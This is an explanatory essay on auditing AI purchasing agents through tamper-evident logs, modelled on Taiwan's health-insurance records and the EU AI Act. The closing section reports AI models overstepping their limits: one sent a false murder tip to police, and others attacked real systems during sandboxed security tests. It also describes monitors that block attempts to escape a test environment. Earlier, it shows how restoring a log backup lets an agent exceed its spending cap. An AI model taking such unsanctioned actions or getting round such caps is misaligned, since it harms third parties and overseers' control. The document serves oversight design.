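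This arrangement protects better against altering the log than against withholding it. If the operator says it has lost the full entries, the manufacturer has only their fingerprints and cannot produce the text. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore leave the parties to agree separately on who stores the evidence and when they must disclose it.

Such an agreement could require the operator to produce any disputed entry within ten days or give up the charge. Taiwan's insurer can already rely on a similar rule. The hospital that scanned a patient's brain twice in three days lost its appeal because its doctors hadn't recorded the reason for the second scan, whether or not they had a good one.

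A storage company could also hold the encrypted entries while another company holds the key, with instructions to release the key in a dispute. The operator couldn't withhold the log, and neither company could read it alone. But the log would be unreadable if either company lost its part, and the manufacturer would be paying two companies to protect a bill of $128. For work on that scale, a second copy on the manufacturer's own server is enough.

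### A log that travels with the agent

The best argument for a portable log is continuity. Suppose the manufacturer changes operators in January. The old operator's agent bought 51 reports in December, and most of them are still current. If the new agent starts without a record of those purchases, it may buy all 51 again for $102. If it can read the old log, it can check for an existing report before each order.

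The old operator has little reason to help a competitor, so the manufacturer's contract would need to give it a right to the log. Taiwanese patients don't have this problem when they change doctors, because the card and the database belong to neither clinic.

An agent that carries the whole log could also reveal too much. A seller that can read it learns what the manufacturer paid other sellers, and may raise its own price. This is another reason to give the agent only a short summary and a pointer to the full log.

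A portable log can be lost with the machine that holds it, but a copy elsewhere would solve that. Restoring an earlier version of the log is harder to prevent. Suppose an agent has a $100 spending limit. On Monday, when it has spent $40, the operator makes a backup. By Tuesday it has spent $98. The server then fails, and the operator restores Monday's backup, which shows only $40 spent. The agent can now spend another $60, for a total of $158.

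Every entry in the restored log is genuine, and the hash chain is intact. A seller that dealt with the agent on Tuesday might notice that its own order is missing, but a new seller couldn't tell that anything was missing. The manufacturer could prevent this by storing the number of the latest entry and having sellers check it before accepting an order, but the portable log would then depend on a central record. Taiwan's chip is much harder to copy or restore than a file. The insurer's database also provides a second check, because a card that went back to an earlier visit number would produce the same number twice.

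### One agent, a hundred copies

Software can also run in many copies at once. Suppose the manufacturer now wants 1,000 suppliers checked, and the operator runs 100 copies of the agent to finish sooner. Each copy gets ten suppliers and starts with the same log and the same unused $100 limit, so together they can spend $10,000.

The first new entry in each of the 100 instances has the same number and the same fingerprint of the previous entry. There are now 100 different logs, all valid, and an auditor who compares two of them will see what looks like an operator keeping a false log alongside the real one.

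Duplicate purchases also don't show up in any single log. Suppose all 100 instances find that their suppliers buy metal from Northgate Steel, so each needs a $2 report on that company. Each instance searches its own log, finds no earlier purchase and orders the report. Every log shows one sensible purchase, but the manufacturer has paid $200 for a report it needed to buy only once.

To prevent this, the operator should give each instance its own identifier and link its first log entry to the original's last one. The operator should also divide the spending limit among the instances, or keep one running total for all of them. The instances also need a shared log of purchases. Before ordering, an instance should reserve "Northgate Steel, standard report" in that log, which should accept only the first request. Searching the log isn't enough, because two instances that search in the same second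 will both find nothing. If the instance with the reservation crashes, the reservation has to expire so that another can place the order.

One card per person works because a person can visit only one clinic at a time. An agent can run many instances at once, but its customer stays the same. The log should therefore belong to the manufacturer's account, with 100 instances writing to it, the way different clinics write to one patient's record.

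### What a single insurer can see

Taiwan's records are valuable partly because one insurer receives nearly all of them. *Digital Health Care in Taiwan* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a book by the insurer's own staff and outside scholars, reports that more than 99 percent of residents have the card.

Finding duplicates doesn't require a single insurer, however. If Taiwan had ten insurers and each patient belonged to one of them, a patient's insurer would still receive the bills for both X-rays. The manufacturer can likewise find its own repeat purchases without seeing anyone else's data.

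A single insurer has a bigger advantage in judging providers, because it sees nearly all of a clinic's insured patients. Suppose the seller of company reports adds four false lines to the invoices of 1,000 customers. Each customer finds an unexplained $8 charge and may put it down to a gap in its own log. Somebody with all the invoices would find $8,000 in errors, all in the seller's favour, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes favour the customer.

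The insurer can also refuse to pay, and few clinics can afford to lose its business. The manufacturer can refuse to pay too, but an operator that loses one customer can look for others.

Even Taiwan's insurer doesn't see everything. Lee and colleagues report that registration fees and patients' own payments made up 23 percent of 2018 revenue at hospitals with revenue above NT$200 million. The two clinics that billed licence check-ups as illnesses took advantage of this gap.

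### Who could play the insurer's part for agents

A large employer comes closest today to the position of Taiwan's single insurer. If it runs thousands of agents, it can require every operator to use the same log format, compare operators with one another and withhold payment for purchases that have no matching log entry. But it sees only its own bills, and a big model provider might refuse to negotiate terms even with a large customer.

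A payment network sees transactions from many customers and can reverse a disputed charge. If 1,000 customers each dispute an $8 charge, the network can connect the complaints. But it normally sees the amount and the seller's name rather than the items bought, and a month of token use may appear as a single payment. It may also earn a fee on every transaction, including unnecessary ones.

A marketplace where agents buy services would know the item, the price and whether the seller delivered. It could give each product a standard code, as the insurer's fee schedule does for a CT scan, and hold payment until the report arrives. Its powers would be the closest to the insurer's, but its interests would differ, because a marketplace that takes a commission gains from repeat orders, while the insurer has a fixed budget to protect. Sellers could also offer discounts to customers who buy directly,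 and the marketplace would have no record of those purchases.

A regulator could demand logs from every company and penalize companies for false ones. But it doesn't pay the bills, so it can't refuse a charge. It would also probably pursue only large or repeated frauds, which makes it little help with the manufacturer's $8.

Customers could also pool their billing records through an industry association without giving it any power over payments. The association could warn members about a seller whose errors are always in the same direction, and each member could then decide whether to withhold payment. Members would have to either share their suppliers' names or find a way to hide them.

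### Taiwan's court ruling on health data

People in Taiwan have argued for more than a decade about what else the insurer may do with its records. According to the Taiwan Association for Human Rights (2022), it and two other civic groups found in 2012 that the insurer was making its data available for research, and demanded that people be able to opt out. The dispute reached the Constitutional Court, which ruled on 12 August 2022.

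The court upheld the rule that lets government bodies and academic institutions use health data for research if nobody can identify the patients from it. But it found that the law didn't say clearly who could store, transmit and share the insurance data, or for what purposes, and that the law gave people no way to stop secondary uses. It also criticised the lack of an independent body to supervise data protection. It gave the authorities three years to fix these problems.

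The legislature passed the National Health Insurance Data Management Act on 2 December 2025, almost four months after that deadline. The Act took effect on 10 August 2026, as SETN's *健保新法上路！「最高罰1000萬」 這情況最重關10年* reported the next day.

The Ministry of Health and Welfare's *National Health Insurance Data Management Act* (2025) limits secondary use to purposes such as research, public health and the duties of government agencies, and bans applications for commercial profit. Researchers must work in a secure environment and may not publish results that identify anyone. Using the data without approval carries a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million. Anyone who breaks into the database, or disrupts it by deleting or altering records without authorisation, faces one to seven years in prison.

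People can opt out at any time, but the Act treats anyone who didn't do so in its first 30 days as having consented. One objection, made in a Taipei Times commentary, is that this makes participation the default and treats the option to leave as enough respect for autonomy. The objection seems strongest for people who never heard about the 30 days. Opting out later doesn't undo earlier uses of the data, and government agencies can still obtain it to carry out their legal duties.

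The opt-out doesn't weaken the insurer's audits. According to the National Health Insurance Administration's form, the opt-out covers only secondary uses and doesn't change the insurer's own processing under the insurance law. If patients could withdraw their claims data from the insurer, they could help a clinic that had given them free ginkgo avoid an audit. Patients do have some choice within secondary use. The administration's guide lists claims, test results, images, care plans and enrolment data as separate categories.

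A contract for agent work could make the same distinction. The operator needs the log to support its bill, and the manufacturer needs it to check the bill, so neither should be able to opt out of that use. Training a new model on the manufacturer's purchases, or selling statistics about its suppliers, is a secondary use, and the operator should ask the manufacturer's permission first. Silence for 30 days would be a poor form of consent, because the operator already knows how to reach its customer.

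Central storage also lets the same staff access many people's data. In 2023, police investigated whether workers in the insurance system were responsible for leaks dating back to 2009, according to Hioe (2025). The National Health Insurance Administration says it keeps an electronic record whenever anyone accesses card information. A company that holds agent logs should also record every access to them, and someone without access to the logs should check that record.

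### Opening only the disputed entries

An outside auditor who investigates six purchases doesn't need to read the manufacturer's other business. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder can encrypt the content of each event with a different key. It derives the keys in two steps, where F is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards:

batch key = F(master secret, batch number)

event key = F(batch key, event number)

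The operator gives the auditor the event keys for the six purchases. The auditor decrypts those entries and checks that their fingerprints match the ones in the log. Six event keys don't reveal the batch key, so the auditor can't decrypt the other entries.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on cooperation. If a court orders the operator to hand over the batch key, the recipient can compute every event key in that batch. The recorder also leaves each event's tool name and time unencrypted, so anyone with the log can see 60 calls to a seller of company reports in one evening and may guess that the manufacturer is reviewing its suppliers.

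Looking for duplicates is also difficult, because the auditor has to compare all 60 orders before knowing which ones to open. The manufacturer could replace each company number with a code computed from the number and a secret key. The same company would always get the same code, so the auditor could find the nine pairs without learning any names, then ask for the 18 entries. An ordinary hash wouldn't hide the names, because the auditor could hash every number in the public company register and look for matches.

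Taiwan's Act requires something similar when the insurer passes data to the ministry. The insurer must first process the data so that nobody can identify a patient without additional information, which it stores separately. An auditor may still be able to guess what some of these codes stand for. For example, an auditor who knows that the manufacturer bought two reports on Harbour Metals on a particular day may be able to identify that company's code from the times in the log.

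### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks, detect substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use.

The Act leaves most of the log's fields open, but it is specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Logs of these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Of the Act's logging rules, these are the most similar to Taiwan's visit record.

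Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs that are under its control. Article 26 gives the same duty to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 21 lets a public authority ask the provider for its logs.

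EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties. The start date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

The manufacturer's supplier checks are probably not a high-risk use, so these articles wouldn't require the operator to keep a log. Even an agent that screened job applicants could comply with a log without prices. Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain or any other tamper evidence, and none of these articles gives a paying customer a general right to read the provider's log. Six months may also be too short for billing disputes. Taiwan's insurer interviewed some patients seven months after their visits, and the largest fraud in its handbook lasted more than 11 years.

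The phrase "under their control" matters for agents because responsibility for them is spread among model developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. Suppose the provider has the model calls, the deployer has the approvals, and a cloud company has the record of what the software ran. Even if each keeps its part for six months, the manufacturer might be unable to combine them without a shared identifier. The manufacturer's contract should therefore specify who keeps which fields, for how long, and which identifier links them.

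### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic included the case in its October report on unintended actions by its models.

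Anthropic was the model provider, operator, user and payer. It presumably had a record of the tip from the first day, but there was no customer to compare that record with a bill. The police had the tip itself as a second record, and apparently learned where it came from only when Anthropic told them. If the model's requests had been signed, as those of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent are, the police would at least have known whom to ask.

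Preparing logs for an outside reader can reveal gaps in a company's own review. In a separate group of incidents, Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a batch that contained a fourth. Anthropic came across that batch in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that was investigating the incidents.

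People can't read all these logs. According to a headline in The Next Web, "Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models." A person who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years. Software has to do most of the reading and pass a small number of cases to people.

Software can also check an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for unexpected internet access and for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The program might not have stopped the false tip, because the model was supposed to be working on real webpages. A broader rule, such as holding every form addressed to a public authority, would have been more likely to stop it.

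The people who can read the log also need a reason to do so, such as the bonuses and payment refusals that Taiwan's insurer used with doctors. The manufacturer could make one employee responsible for the log and withhold every payment until that person has matched the invoice against it.

How often that employee should check depends on how much harm a delay would do. If a fault wastes $12 a day, a daily check limits the loss to about $12 and a monthly check to about $360. The manufacturer can recover some of that money later, but it can't take back a message to the police or an email to a competitor, so the agent's software should hold actions like these until a person approves them.
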